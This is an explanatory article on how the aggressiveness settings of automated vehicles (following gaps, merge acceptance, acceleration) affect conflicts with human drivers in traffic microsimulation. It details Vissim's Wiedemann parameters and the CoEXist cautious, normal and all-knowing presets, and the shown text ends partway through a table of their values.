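# How the aggressiveness settings of automated vehicles change conflicts with human-driven vehicles

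## Automated vehicles, mixed traffic and what aggressiveness means

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake. Its engineers must choose how closely it follows the car ahead, how small a gap it enters, how hard it accelerates and how fast it goes. Any parameter or profile that determines one of these behaviors is an aggressiveness setting. Automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, so these settings affect people outside the vehicle as well as its passengers. Researchers have mostly used computer simulation to try to find which settings lead to fewer near-collisions between automated and human-driven vehicles.

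A car joins a motorway from a slip road at 20 metres per second, while a human driver in the lane it is entering is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If the car moves over 8 metres ahead of the human driver, the gap closes at 5 metres per second, and the two would collide in 1.6 seconds if neither changed speed. A driver who needs one second to react uses up 5 of the 8 metres before braking, and then has to decelerate at about 4 m/s² to lose the speed difference in the remaining 3 metres. That is hard braking, and whoever is following has to brake too. If the car had moved over 40 metres ahead, the driver would have needed to decelerate at less than 0.4 m/s², which is possible by easing off the accelerator.

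A joining car set to refuse any space shorter than 100 metres has no trouble in light traffic. In heavier traffic it finds no space that long, so it slows, reaches the end of the slip road and stops, blocking the lane. The driver behind has just seen a space that most people would take, and may already be accelerating towards the stopped car.

In 2018, one of Apple's self-driving test vehicles was merging onto an expressway in Sunnyvale, California, at one mile per hour when a human driver ran into the back of it at 15, according to CBS News' *Apple Self-Driving SUV Rear-Ended In Sunnyvale*. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told the station that the Apple car did not seem to have done anything wrong but was perhaps too cautious. "The issue is whether the other drivers are expecting them to behave that way," he said. A single low-speed crash is not enough to estimate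 how often this happens, but it does show that a vehicle can be blameless in a collision that a different setting might have prevented.

### The vehicles and the traffic

The standard scale for automated vehicles, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), treats the person at the wheel as the driver at Levels 0 to 2. That person must supervise any automated features, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the steering wheel. At Levels 3 to 5 the system drives while it is engaged, although at Level 3 the person must take over on request. A car that centres itself in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead while a human watches is at Level 2. A taxi that drives itself around part of a city with nobody in the driver's seat is at Level 4.

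The automation levels define who is responsible and where the system can operate, but not driving style. Olstam, Johansson and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Approach for Handling Uncertainties Related to Behaviour and Vehicle Mixes* that two vehicles at the same level can drive quite differently. Knowing that a vehicle is Level 4 therefore does not tell us how much room it leaves.

In mixed traffic, automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, and the penetration rate is the proportion of those vehicles that are automated. The time gap is the time a following vehicle needs, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead. For the human driver in the example, 8 metres is a time gap of 0.32 seconds and 40 metres is 1.6 seconds. Gap acceptance is the rule for how large a space in other traffic must be before a vehicle merges, crosses or turns.

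Human drivers accept quite short gaps when they cut in. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured these gaps in recordings made by vehicles of Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company. The median gap was 9.6 metres when drivers cut in ahead of another human-driven car and 7.6 metres when they cut in ahead of the Waymo vehicle.

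The 8-metre merge would probably count as a conflict, an encounter in which two road users would collide or nearly collide unless one of them changed speed or course. Researchers count conflicts using a threshold, for instance on the time left before contact, and disagree about where to set it.

### Four things called aggressiveness

An aggressive human driver tends to tailgate, squeeze into small gaps, accelerate and brake hard, and weave, all together. An automated vehicle's software controls these behaviors with separate settings, and raising one need not raise the others. Changing any one of them can improve or reduce safety.

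**Close following** leaves less time to react. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard. If the leader brakes to a stop, both cars need the same braking distance, so the follower avoids a collision only if its time gap is longer than its reaction delay. Software that reacts in 0.5 seconds and follows at 0.9 seconds has the same 0.4-second margin as a human who reacts in 1.1 seconds and follows at 1.5. A short time gap is therefore less dangerous for a follower that reacts quickly. But the follower's quick reactions don't help the human driver behind it, and a car that follows closely must brake promptly and often hard. A long time gap gives everyone more room but can also tempt other drivers to move into the space.

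A vehicle that accepts small gaps forces other people to brake, as at the slip road, while one that accepts only large gaps waits and stops where nobody expects it. Excess caution can also come from something other than the gap setting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated town. In one run it stopped partway through a left turn on a green light and obstructed the traffic behind it. The software had predicted that a car on the cross street would drive straight through a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic signals. Drivers stuck behind such a car cannot tell whether a prediction error or a timid setting made it stop.

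**Hard acceleration and braking** are uncomfortable and can surprise a follower, but in the slip-road example hard acceleration makes the small gap workable. If the joining car speeds up at 2 m/s², the human driver closes 6.25 of the 8 metres available before the speeds match, and nobody has to brake. At 1 m/s² the distance needed is 12.5 metres, so the human driver must act. A designer who made the car accept short gaps but softened its acceleration for the passengers' comfort would therefore leave human drivers to resolve the conflict.

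**High speed with frequent lane changes** most clearly increases the risk. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so going from 25 to 30 metres per second lengthens it by 44%, and each lane change requires judging another gap. But a car that keeps exactly to the speed limit while surrounding traffic exceeds it will be overtaken more often, by vehicles that change lanes to pass it.

The ready-made settings that many simulation studies use do not change following distance, lane-change gaps, acceleration and speed together. *Effects on Traffic Performance Due to Heterogeneity of Automated Vehicles on Motorways* (Postigo, Olstam and Rydergren, 2021) lists the values for three profiles in the traffic program PTV Vissim: cautious, normal, and an aggressive one called "all-knowing". The all-knowing vehicle follows 0.7 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 0.9 for the normal one.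 But when changing lanes it keeps 75% of its usual safety distance, while the normal vehicle keeps 60%, so both accept nearly the same gap, a little over half a second. All three profiles aim for a speed within 2 km/h of the limit. Switching from cautious to all-knowing therefore changes following distance and acceleration a great deal but barely changes speed.

Actual driving software can be just as uneven. Liu and colleagues rated each manoeuvre by Autoware.Universe on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Behind a leader that was cruising or slowing down, the software was ultra-conservative in every run. When a vehicle travelling the same way encroached on its lane, it was aggressive in 51% of runs and ultra-conservative in 32% during the approach to the encounter. Autoware.Universe is research software that crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as human drivers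 do, so these results don't indicate how commercial fleets behave, but they do show that one label for a whole vehicle can mislead.

Other drivers use "aggressive" more loosely. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) reports a merging experiment in which the automated cars were marked by colour. Some participants said that these cars "seemed more aggressive" or "tried to get ahead", and some were frustrated because they could not read the cars' intentions. A car can seem aggressive even if its settings include neither a short time gap nor a small accepted gap.

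### Why researchers simulate

Comparing two settings directly, by putting both on the road and counting crashes, would be slow because crashes are rare. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, put deaths in the first half of the year at 16,750. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles.

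Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, worked out what such rates mean for testing. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a fatality, and C is the confidence wanted, then the number of fatality-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

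Less serious crashes are more frequent, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles. At the 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, the 96 crashes needed for a precision of 20% accumulate in about 50 million miles. But comparing settings requires that distance for each one, on similar roads, and a precision of 20% would still miss a modest difference between them.

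Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so its fleet's crash rate can now be compared with that of human drivers. The same comparison isn't possible for other operators because only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an American insurers' safety institute. Waymo's miles also reflect its own tuning, so they can't be used to tell what the same cars would have done with half the time gap.

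High penetration rates pose a different obstacle, because traffic with that many automated vehicles does not exist. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. The US death toll and death rate together imply about 1.6 trillion miles of driving in the first half of 2026, some 6,000 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had gone in their whole history. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) notes that computer vision now extracts vehicle tracks and conflicts from ordinary video fairly easily, but there is no motorway to film on which 60% of the vehicles drive themselves.

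Researchers therefore use microsimulation, which moves each simulated vehicle individually by rules for following, lane-changing and yielding, and lets them set the penetration rate directly. Postigo and colleagues simulated a short stretch of German motorway at penetration rates from 0 to 100% in steps of 20, with 21 different mixes of the three profiles and seven levels of traffic. That made 742 scenarios, far more than any road trial could cover, and they ran each one ten times with different random numbers. They measured throughput and delay, but studies of conflicts use the same kind of simulation.

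A traffic simulation needs a model of how the automated vehicle behaves, and Olstam and colleagues describe three ways to supply one. A researcher can adjust the parameters of a model written for human drivers, replace that model with a purpose-built one, or connect the traffic program to a detailed simulation of a vehicle with its sensors and controls. Adjusting parameters is among the simplest and most common methods, and in Vissim it usually means adjusting a model of human car-following named after Rainer Wiedemann. Olstam and colleagues doubt that new parameter values alone can turn a model of human driving into a model of automated driving.

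### From a setting to a safety claim

Most published claims about aggressiveness and safety in mixed traffic are therefore reached in four steps. A researcher chooses a setting, say a time gap of 0.7 seconds. A simulation program uses it to generate thousands of vehicle tracks in time steps of about a tenth of a second. Other software counts the conflicts in these tracks. The researcher then compares two counts and concludes that the aggressive setting is safer, or more dangerous, at this penetration rate on this road.

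An error at any step carries through to the final result. The chosen time gap may not match any vehicle on sale. The simulated trajectories depend on the simulated human drivers as much as on the automated ones, and Alhuraish and colleagues argue that simulators, which take their gap-acceptance values from traffic between human drivers, understate how often and how sharply people cut in on automated vehicles. The number of conflicts counted also depends on the threshold used to define a conflict.

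The step from conflicts to crashes is the hardest to check. *Human Driver Temperament* (2026), a simulation study of an attack on cars' radio links, explains that researchers count conflicts because simulated crashes are rare and unreliable, and cites earlier work that found no settled threshold and no fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes. A setting that halves the number of conflicts may therefore cut crashes by much more or much less than half, and if the conflicts it removes are the mild ones, it may barely change the number of crashes.

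## How Wiedemann's car-following model works and what its settings do

In 1974 Rainer Wiedemann published a traffic model at the University of Karlsruhe based on the limits of what drivers can perceive. Stebens (1995), in *Traffic Simulation with the Wiedemann Model*, explains the idea with a driver at night who glances at a pair of headlights in the mirror. The driver can't see the other car's speed directly, but can tell that it is coming closer if the headlights look further apart at the next glance. If the change is too small to notice, the driver does nothing.

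The same limit applies to the car ahead. A car of width w at distance d fills an angle of roughly w/d in the follower's view, and if the follower closes on it at a speed Δv, that angle grows at about w·Δv/d². In Durrani's interactive online guide to the model, drivers likewise react once this rate passes a threshold. The smallest speed difference a driver can notice therefore rises with the square of the distance, so it is four times as large at 100 metres as at 50.

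A driver who perceives speed and distance imperfectly never holds an exact gap. According to *Operating principles of the car following model*, in PTV Group's manual for its Vissim software, a driver closing on a slower car begins to brake at a personal threshold of perception, misjudges the leader's speed and ends up driving slightly slower than the leader. The gap then widens until the driver notices, accelerates a little and starts to close it again. In *Microscopic Simulation and Impact Assessment of the Coexistence of Automated and Conventional Vehicles*, Dahl, Fléchon and colleagues (2018) call models of this type psycho-physical because they include human shortcomings in perceiving speed and distance and in operating the car.

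### Four driving states

At every time step, the simulated driver is in one of four states, each with its own rule for acceleration. PTV Group's *Driving states in the traffic flow model according to Wiedemann* calls these states free driving, approaching, following and braking.

In free driving, no vehicle ahead affects the driver, who travels at a desired speed. Drivers enter the approaching state when they notice a slower vehicle ahead, which happens from farther away when the speed difference is larger. They then brake so that the speed difference reaches zero just as the gap reaches a desired safety distance.

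Following begins once the speeds nearly match and the gap is close to that distance. The driver no longer brakes or accelerates deliberately, but imperfect pedal control makes the speed difference swing around zero. If the leader pulls away, the driver returns to free driving.

The following driver starts braking with medium to high deceleration when the gap falls below the desired safety distance, either because the leader has slowed abruptly or because another vehicle has cut in.

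The model can be drawn as a chart with the gap on one axis and the speed difference on the other. Each state is a region of the chart, and a vehicle changes state when it crosses a border. The model's settings move the borders. Georgia Institute of Technology's *PTV-VISSIM Module 7 Appendix A Calibration Guidance* (2024) traces single vehicles on such a chart. They start at a large gap, slow down, and then loop repeatedly within a small region.

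In Georgia Tech's simulation of a four-lane motorway section with default settings, only about 8 to 13% of vehicles were in the following state in heavy traffic. Fluctuations within the queue and lane changes by drivers trying to reach their desired speed kept moving the rest into the other states. So when a modeller shortens the following distance, most vehicles are not holding that distance at any given moment.

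### From Wiedemann 74 to Wiedemann 99

Vissim includes two versions of the model, which differ mainly in how the desired distance grows with speed. Wiedemann 74, an improved form of the original, uses the square root of speed:

d = ax + (bxadd + bxmult · z) · √v

Here v is the speed in metres per second, ax is the distance between stationary cars, and z is a random number between 0 and 1, centred on 0.5. PTV Group's *Defining the Wiedemann 74 model parameters* gives defaults of 2, 2 and 3 for ax, bxadd and bxmult, so an average driver at 20 m/s wants to stay 17.7 metres behind the car ahead.

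Wiedemann 99 adds a few feet of clearance to a fixed time gap, so the distance grows steadily with speed. With the default settings for an average driver, Wiedemann 74 keeps the longer distance below about 58 km/h and Wiedemann 99 above it, although PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter car following model* gives the crossover as 80 km/h. The Texas Department of Transportation's guidance, *Driving Behavior*, assigns Wiedemann 99 mainly to freeways. Researchers also choose it to represent automated vehicles, because it has more settings to change and because the test vehicles that Dahl and colleagues describe kept an almost constant time gap.

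Its core is one line:

desired safety distance = CC0 + CC1 × speed

CC0 is the standstill distance in metres and CC1 is a time in seconds. With the defaults of 1.5 metres and 0.9 seconds, a driver at 20 m/s wants a gap of 1.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.5 metres. CC2, 4 metres by default, is how far the driver lets the gap grow beyond this distance, so the following state at 20 m/s runs from 19.5 to 23.5 metres. The width of this band is constant in Wiedemann 99, whereas it increased with speed in the 1974 model.

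CC3 determines how early the driver starts braking for a slower vehicle. Its default is −8, meaning eight seconds before the gap would reach the top of the band if neither vehicle changed speed:

braking starts at a gap of CC0 + CC1 × speed + CC2 + 8 × closing speed

CC4, CC5 and CC6 are the thresholds of perception. Vissim's own code is not public, but Eclipse SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, contains a version of Wiedemann 99 that spells them out. Counting the speed difference as negative when the follower is closing, and with d for the gap in metres, the driver notices

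closing, when the difference is below CC4 − CC6 × d² / 10,000

opening, when it is above CC5 + CC6 × d² / 10,000

The d² term is Wiedemann's angular threshold. With the default CC6 of 11.44 and CC4 of −0.35, a driver 20 metres behind the leader notices the gap closing once the closing speed reaches 0.8 m/s. The speed needed rises to 3.2 m/s at 50 metres and 11.8 m/s at 100 metres.

The table gives all ten settings. The defaults come from *VISSIM Calibration Parameters for Louisiana*, a sheet from the state's transport department, and are converted to metric units.

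| Setting | Default | What it controls | More aggressive when |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | 1.5 m | Gap between stopped vehicles | Smaller |
| CC1 | 0.9 s | Time gap added to CC0 | Smaller |
| CC2 | 4.0 m | Extra distance the driver tolerates before closing up | Smaller (sits closer on average) |
| CC3 | −8 s | How early braking for a slower leader starts | Nearer zero (later, harder braking) |
| CC4 | −0.35 m/s | Closing speed the driver tolerates while following | Unclear: nearer zero means steadier, tighter following |
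| CC5 | 0.35 m/s | Opening speed the driver tolerates while following | Unclear, as for CC4 |
| CC6 | 11.44 per m·s | How fast perception worsens with distance | Larger (notices a slower leader later) |
| CC7 | 0.25 m/s² | Strength of the small speed changes while following | Larger (jerkier) |
| CC8 | 3.5 m/s² | Acceleration from standstill | Larger |
| CC9 | 1.5 m/s² | Acceleration at 80 km/h | Larger |

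CC1 matters most. In a Georgia Tech test, a car with a desired speed of 75 mph followed one doing 70 mph, and only CC1 varied. At settings of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 seconds, the median spacing was about 23, 34 and 53 metres, or 0.7, 1.1 and 1.7 seconds. Each time gap is about 0.2 seconds longer than the setting because CC0 and CC2 add distance. When a study reports that its vehicles follow at 0.9 seconds, it matters whether that is the setting or the measured gap.

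Reducing CC2 brings vehicles closer together, but in Georgia Tech's runs it also produced more slow traffic at high flows, probably because a narrower band lets vehicles enter the braking state more easily. The settings also interact. Tripling CC4 and CC5 had little effect at the default CC1 but cut the road's capacity considerably when CC1 was 0.5 seconds. Georgia Tech concludes that modellers can't calculate the right values from the formulas and have to find them by running the model and comparing the results with real traffic.

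CC8 and CC9 set upper limits on acceleration, but the vehicle type's desired and maximum acceleration curves also apply. Raising CC8 to make an automated vehicle pull away faster may therefore have no effect if one of those curves already limits acceleration to a lower value.

### What changes between versions

PTV Group has reworded these definitions several times, and some of the changes affect what a given number means, most clearly for CC3. The 2020 manual page described CC3 as a perception threshold, counted in seconds before the driver reaches the safety distance. The 2021 version still counted from the safety distance but called CC3 a threshold for entering the following state. The current definition, in *Defining the Wiedemann 99 model parameters* for Vissim 2025, counts from the maximum safety distance, which is longer by CC2. With the default settings, this moves the start of braking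 by 4 metres. The pages do not make clear whether the software changed or only its description.

The descriptions of CC4 and CC5 contradict each other. According to the 2020 and 2021 pages, low values make the driver more sensitive to what the leader does. Georgia Tech, citing the manual, says that higher absolute values give "a more sensitive driver reaction". The formulas show that low values make the driver more sensitive, because the driver crosses a small threshold sooner. Georgia Tech's own plots support this, since the follower's speed varied over a wider range with CC4 and CC5 at ±1.05.

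Differences in units are a smaller source of confusion. PTV Group gives CC6 in 1/(m·s), while Eclipse SUMO labels the same number in ten-thousandths of a radian per second. Many American guides list CC0 and CC2 in feet, so the default CC2 of 4 metres appears in their tables as 13.12.

Accepted values vary even for human drivers. For basic freeway sections, Louisiana suggests a CC1 between 0.85 and 1.05 seconds. Wisconsin DOT's *VISSIM Calibration Settings* (2021) allows 0.7 to 3.0 seconds, which gives a following distance of 22 to 91 metres at 30 m/s. The Texas guidance tells modellers to change only CC0, CC1 and CC2. Georgia Tech's reason for such restraint is that the default values have worked in many projects, and each further change requires the modeller to check that the traffic still behaves sensibly.

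### Settings for changing lanes

The CC settings apply to vehicles in the same lane. Merging depends on a separate group of settings, in which Vissim distinguishes lane changes a vehicle needs to stay on its route, such as leaving a slip road, from those it makes to go faster.

For a necessary lane change, the modeller sets how hard the vehicle may brake and how hard it may make the vehicle behind it in the new lane brake. Louisiana lists maximums of 4 and 3 m/s². These apply only at the last point where the vehicle can still wait, which Vissim calls the emergency stop position. PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior* explains that the accepted deceleration falls by 1 m/s² for each set distance before that point. If that distance is 100 metres, a driver willing to impose 3 m/s² at the end of the slip road will impose only 2 m/s² a hundred metres earlier.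 Raising either maximum or increasing the distance makes merging more aggressive.

A vehicle that never finds a gap stops at the emergency stop position, like the timid car on the slip road in the opening example. Vissim lets it wait there for a maximum time, then deletes it from the network and writes a warning to an error file. That file is important when comparing cautious and aggressive settings, because deleting a stranded vehicle also removes any conflicts it would have caused later, which makes the cautious setting look better than it is.

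When a vehicle changes lanes, Vissim multiplies the desired safety distance by a reduction factor, 0.6 by default. The reduced distance applies to both the new leader and the vehicle behind in the new lane. At 15 m/s the desired distance is 15 metres, so a driver will change lanes with 9 metres ahead and 9 metres behind. Afterwards the full 15 metres apply again, so the vehicle behind is too close and has to fall back. A larger factor makes lane changes more cautious. Whatever the factor, at least 0.5 metres must remain between the vehicles.

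Because the reduction factor multiplies a distance that depends on CC1, shortening the following distance also shortens the gap a vehicle accepts when changing lanes. Before Vissim 2026, users could change the "aggressiveness" of optional lane changes only through this safety distance, as PTV Group's *Applications and driving behavior parameters of lane changing* explains. Vissim 2026 added settings for how much an optional lane change may force the vehicle behind to brake, according to PTV Group's *Important changes compared to previous versions*. Studies that used older versions could vary an automated vehicle's following and its optional overtaking independently only by adjusting the reduction factor.

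Other settings control how much drivers help others change lanes. By default, a trailing driver will brake at up to 3 m/s² to let a vehicle in, and gives up if harder braking would be needed. An optional rule also makes drivers change lanes to clear space. Raising the cooperative braking limit makes a vehicle more accommodating, so a modeller who raises every deceleration setting to create an "aggressive" vehicle also makes it easier for its neighbours to merge.

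### Settings for crossing and turning

Where two roads cross or join, Vissim marks the overlap as a conflict area and the modeller gives one road priority. PTV Group's *Attributes of conflict areas* defines two gaps that a yielding driver looks for. The front gap is the time from when the rear of a priority vehicle leaves the area to when the front of the yielding vehicle enters it. The rear gap is the time from when the yielding vehicle leaves to when the next priority vehicle arrives. Both are 0.5 seconds by default, so a driver who needs 3 seconds to clear the overlap looks for an opening of about 4 seconds between two priority vehicles. With a rear gap of zero, the same driver would clear the area just as the next car reached it.

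Safety analysts look for conflicts at crossings by measuring post-encroachment time, which is nearly the same interval as the rear gap. The modeller's choice of rear gap therefore partly determines the conflict count before the simulation starts, although PTV Group warns that the actual gaps can differ from the ones set.

Where the roads join, another factor sets how much of a priority vehicle's safety distance an entering vehicle must respect. At 1.0 the entering vehicle must respect the full distance, and at 0.5 it can enter with half. Drivers also close up near traffic lights. *Micro-simulation guide for automated vehicles* (Sukennik, 2020) gives a default factor of 0.6 for the safety distance around the stop line, and suggests 1 for automated vehicles if the modeller expects them not to bunch up there.

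### One follower, traced through the states

In this example, a driver who wants to go at 20 m/s (72 km/h) is 100 metres behind a leader travelling at that speed. All settings are at their defaults, and there is no random variation.

The leader slows to 15 m/s over five seconds. The gap shrinks to 87.5 metres and the follower is now closing at 5 m/s. At that distance a driver notices only closing speeds above 9.1 m/s, so the follower stays in free driving at 20 m/s.

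The gap keeps shrinking by 5 metres every second. At 64 metres the threshold has fallen to 5 m/s, so the driver could now notice the closing speed, but CC3 still delays the reaction. To follow at the leader's speed, the driver will want a gap of 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15 metres. The following band extends this to 19 metres, and eight seconds of closing at 5 m/s add another 40. The driver therefore starts braking at 59 metres and enters the approaching state.

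It has to lose 5 m/s in the 44 metres between there and the desired distance, which takes a deceleration of

5² / (2 × 44) = 0.28 m/s²

for about 18 seconds. Lifting a foot off the accelerator would do it.

Near the end, at a gap of about 16 metres, the closing speed drops below 0.6 m/s, the driver can no longer perceive it, and the car enters the following state. The car keeps slowing slightly, and the gap starts to widen once it is slower than the leader. When it is more than 0.6 m/s slower, the driver speeds up. If the car gains and loses speed at the CC7 rate of 0.25 m/s², each swing lasts about five seconds and moves the gap by roughly a metre and a half.

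Now the leader brakes at 3 m/s². Wiedemann's original program recalculated each driver's acceleration once a second, which, Stebens explains, was also the driver's reaction time. After that second the leader is down to 12 m/s and the gap to 14.5 metres, less than the desired 15, so the follower is in the braking state. The 1974 braking formula, as Durrani writes it out, copies the leader's deceleration and adds enough to remove the closing speed before the gap shrinks to the standstill distance:

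3 + 3² / (2 × (14.5 − 1.5)) = 3.3 m/s²

A further small term adds braking in proportion to how far the driver is inside the desired distance. The resulting deceleration is about twelve times that of the gentle approach. Simulations now use much shorter time steps, which Stebens recommended because the one-second step was a large source of numerical error. With shorter steps, the follower starts to brake sooner.

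With CC1 at 0.5 seconds instead of 0.9 in the same example, the desired distance at 15 m/s falls to 9 metres and the approach begins at 53 metres instead of 59. The deceleration stays at 0.28 m/s² because the whole manoeuvre has moved 6 metres closer to the leader. The shorter gap matters only when the leader brakes hard. Starting from 10 metres, the follower then has to decelerate at 3.6 m/s². Halving CC3 to −4 seconds instead leaves the final distance unchanged, but the approach begins at 39 metres and the deceleration nearly doubles, to 0.52 m/s². A study that reports only the time gap of its aggressive vehicle therefore omits CC3, the setting that determines how abruptly the vehicle approaches the one ahead.

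### What the model assumes about the driver

In Wiedemann's model, drivers perceive imperfectly, differ from one another and always want to keep a safe distance. CC4 to CC6 represent the imperfect perception, and together with CC2 and CC7 they make the gap to the vehicle ahead grow and shrink. CC6 produces the behavior most like a real driver's inattention, in which the driver closes in on a distant vehicle for a long time without noticing.

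Simulated drivers differ for several reasons, only some of which the user can see. Users can edit the distributions of desired speeds and accelerations. CC1 is also a distribution, and each vehicle keeps its own place in it, so a driver who follows closely does so all along the road. CC0 does not vary, whereas the standstill distance in Wiedemann 74 varies by up to a metre either way. Sukennik describes further variation built into the program, which affects the safety distances, the desired accelerations and decelerations, and the driver's estimate of how hard to brake. Users cannot adjust this variation, but since Vissim 11 they have been able to turn it off, in which case the program uses median values. It is on by default for human drivers.

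The versions differ in free driving. PTV Group describes a driver whose speed wavers around the desired speed even on an empty road. *Simulation of Autonomous Vehicles Based on Wiedemann's Car Following Model* (Zeidler, Buck and colleagues, 2018) reports that this is true of Wiedemann 74, while vehicles under Wiedemann 99 hold their desired speed exactly.

The wish to keep a safe distance is built into the model's rules, although no setting is named after it. Whenever the gap falls below the desired distance, the driver brakes, however short the modeller has made that distance. None of the four states allows for a driver who tailgates to make someone move over, or who looks at a phone. Vissim treats inattention as a separate option. PTV Group's *What's new in PTV Vissim/Viswalk 2025* (2024) presents a tool that can add lapses of attention and driving errors across the whole simulated traffic,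 to test an automated vehicle among difficult drivers, and notes that this raises the probability of collisions. The same tool offers ready-made driving styles from very comfort-oriented to very aggressive. Without such options, near-misses in a simulation arise mainly where the rules bring vehicles close together, at lane changes and crossings, or where the vehicle ahead brakes sharply, whereas real crashes have many more causes.

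For automated vehicles, Sukennik advises modellers to turn off the model's internal random variation, cut CC4 and CC5, and reduce CC2 and CC6 to as low as zero. These changes remove most of the human imperfection, but the model keeps its four states and the rule that a driver always tries to restore the desired distance. The adjusted model may still not be a fair description of driving software. PTV Group has since provided an alternative in Vissim 2025, a model of adaptive cruise control that has counterparts to CC0 and CC1 and regulates the time gap directly.

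## The cautious, normal and aggressive presets and where their numbers come from

Until 2018 Vissim had no ready-made automated vehicles, so researchers chose their own values for the settings described above. The engineering consultancy Atkins, for example, changed Vissim's following and lane-changing settings to create nine vehicles, from cautious to assertive, based on statements in the literature about how automated vehicles would drive. Olstam and colleagues note that Atkins simulated each of the nine at penetration rates from 0 to 100% but never mixed them in the same traffic. They also cite a literature review that found researchers had no field data for calibration because vehicles at Level 3 and above were still immature. Every study made its own assumptions about what the vehicles could do, so two studies could reach different conclusions about automated vehicles simply because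 they had simulated different ones.

CoEXist, an EU-funded project that ran from May 2017 to April 2020, tried to supply a common set of parameter values to help city road authorities plan for automated vehicles. PTV Group took part. The values did not become universal. For LEVITATE, another EU project, Chaudhry, Sha and colleagues used a literature review to draw up separate parameter sets for a different program, Aimsun Next, in *Behavioural parameters for CAVs*. But CoEXist's values come with Vissim, so anyone who simulates a "cautious" or "aggressive" automated vehicle there is probably starting from them.

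### Four driving logics

CoEXist's researchers defined four styles of automated driving, which they called driving logics, by what the vehicle can do. They did not specify the sensors or software each would need.

A **rail-safe** vehicle follows a fixed path and must be able to brake for anything that could enter it. Olstam and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on a pavement one metre from the path, who could step out at 1 m/s, leaving the vehicle one second to stop. If it carries standing passengers and can brake at no more than 1.2 m/s², it must pass the pedestrian at 1.2 m/s or less, about walking pace. With seated, belted passengers, it can do 18 km/h. This logic suits shuttles in ports, factories and reserved lanes, and PTV Group left it out of Vissim's default file.

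The **cautious** vehicle aims to avoid accidents it would be responsible for, while the rail-safe vehicle aims to avoid all accidents. The cautious vehicle slows down where its view is blocked and enters a gap only if there is room to stop on either side of the manoeuvre. It assumes that other people behave reasonably, for example that pedestrians won't jump into the road and cars in the next lane won't suddenly cut in. Olstam and colleagues explain this logic by an expected shift in liability for accidents from drivers to manufacturers, whose executives would then want a following distance they could defend in court.

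The **normal** vehicle drives much like a person, but without random variation and always within the road rules. It reacts faster than a human but predicts less well. The researchers assumed these differences roughly cancel out, so it accepts gaps about the same size as those a human driver accepts.

The **all-knowing** vehicle perceives its surroundings perfectly and predicts what every other road user will do, using data from other vehicles and roadside sensors. It can therefore keep short gaps and even force its way into traffic without being responsible for an accident. If communication fails, it may fall back to the normal or cautious logic. Olstam and colleagues call this vehicle an extreme case that nobody will build in the foreseeable future.

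The project also assumed that a vehicle changes its driving logic with the type of road. Even the most advanced vehicles in its scenarios use the all-knowing logic only on motorways and arterial roads. They switch to normal on urban streets, where pedestrians and cyclists are close by, and to cautious in spaces shared with them. A modeller who runs the all-knowing preset on an ordinary city street is therefore using it outside the conditions its designers assumed.

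### How all-knowing became aggressive

PTV Group added the cautious, normal and all-knowing logics to Vissim 11, released in October 2018 (Sukennik, 2020, *PTV Vissim extension*). Earlier that year, Groves (2018) called the last of these "AV All-knowing" in *Preparing the transition to Automated Vehicles*, but it became "aggressive" in the commercial program. The Vissim 2025 manual uses both names, listing it as "AV aggressive (CoEXist) (all knowing)" (PTV Group, *Defining driving behavior in a driving behavior parameter set*).

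In CoEXist's definition, the vehicle can leave short gaps because it has information about what the car ahead is about to do. The new name, "aggressive", instead suggests a driver who accepts more risk, and a reader who learns that aggressive vehicles had more conflicts in a simulation will naturally attribute those conflicts to risk-taking.

The preset doesn't predict anything, but it does look further ahead than the others. According to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Following behavior*, it takes account of 10 vehicles and objects such as red lights, compared with 2 for the other automated presets. Otherwise it uses the same Wiedemann rules as a simulated human, with different numbers. Olstam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not implement the closer cooperation between vehicles that could benefit the all-knowing logic. The simulated vehicle therefore keeps the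 short gaps of that logic with little of its foresight, and may get into conflicts that a vehicle with that foresight would avoid. But it also measures distances and speeds without error and has no reaction time at a green light, so it may do better than a real vehicle with the same time gap.

Sukennik cautions that conflict thresholds developed for human drivers may not apply to an all-knowing vehicle, which might drive at short distances without being as unsafe as a human at the same distance.

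### The published values

Olstam and colleagues published the values below in September 2020. Two of the co-authors worked for PTV Group. The last column lists Vissim's defaults for human drivers.

| Setting | Cautious | Normal | All-knowing ("aggressive") | Human default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC0, standstill distance | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| CC1, time gap | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 0.7 s (0.9 s behind a conventional vehicle) | 0.9 s |
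| CC2, following variation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 m |
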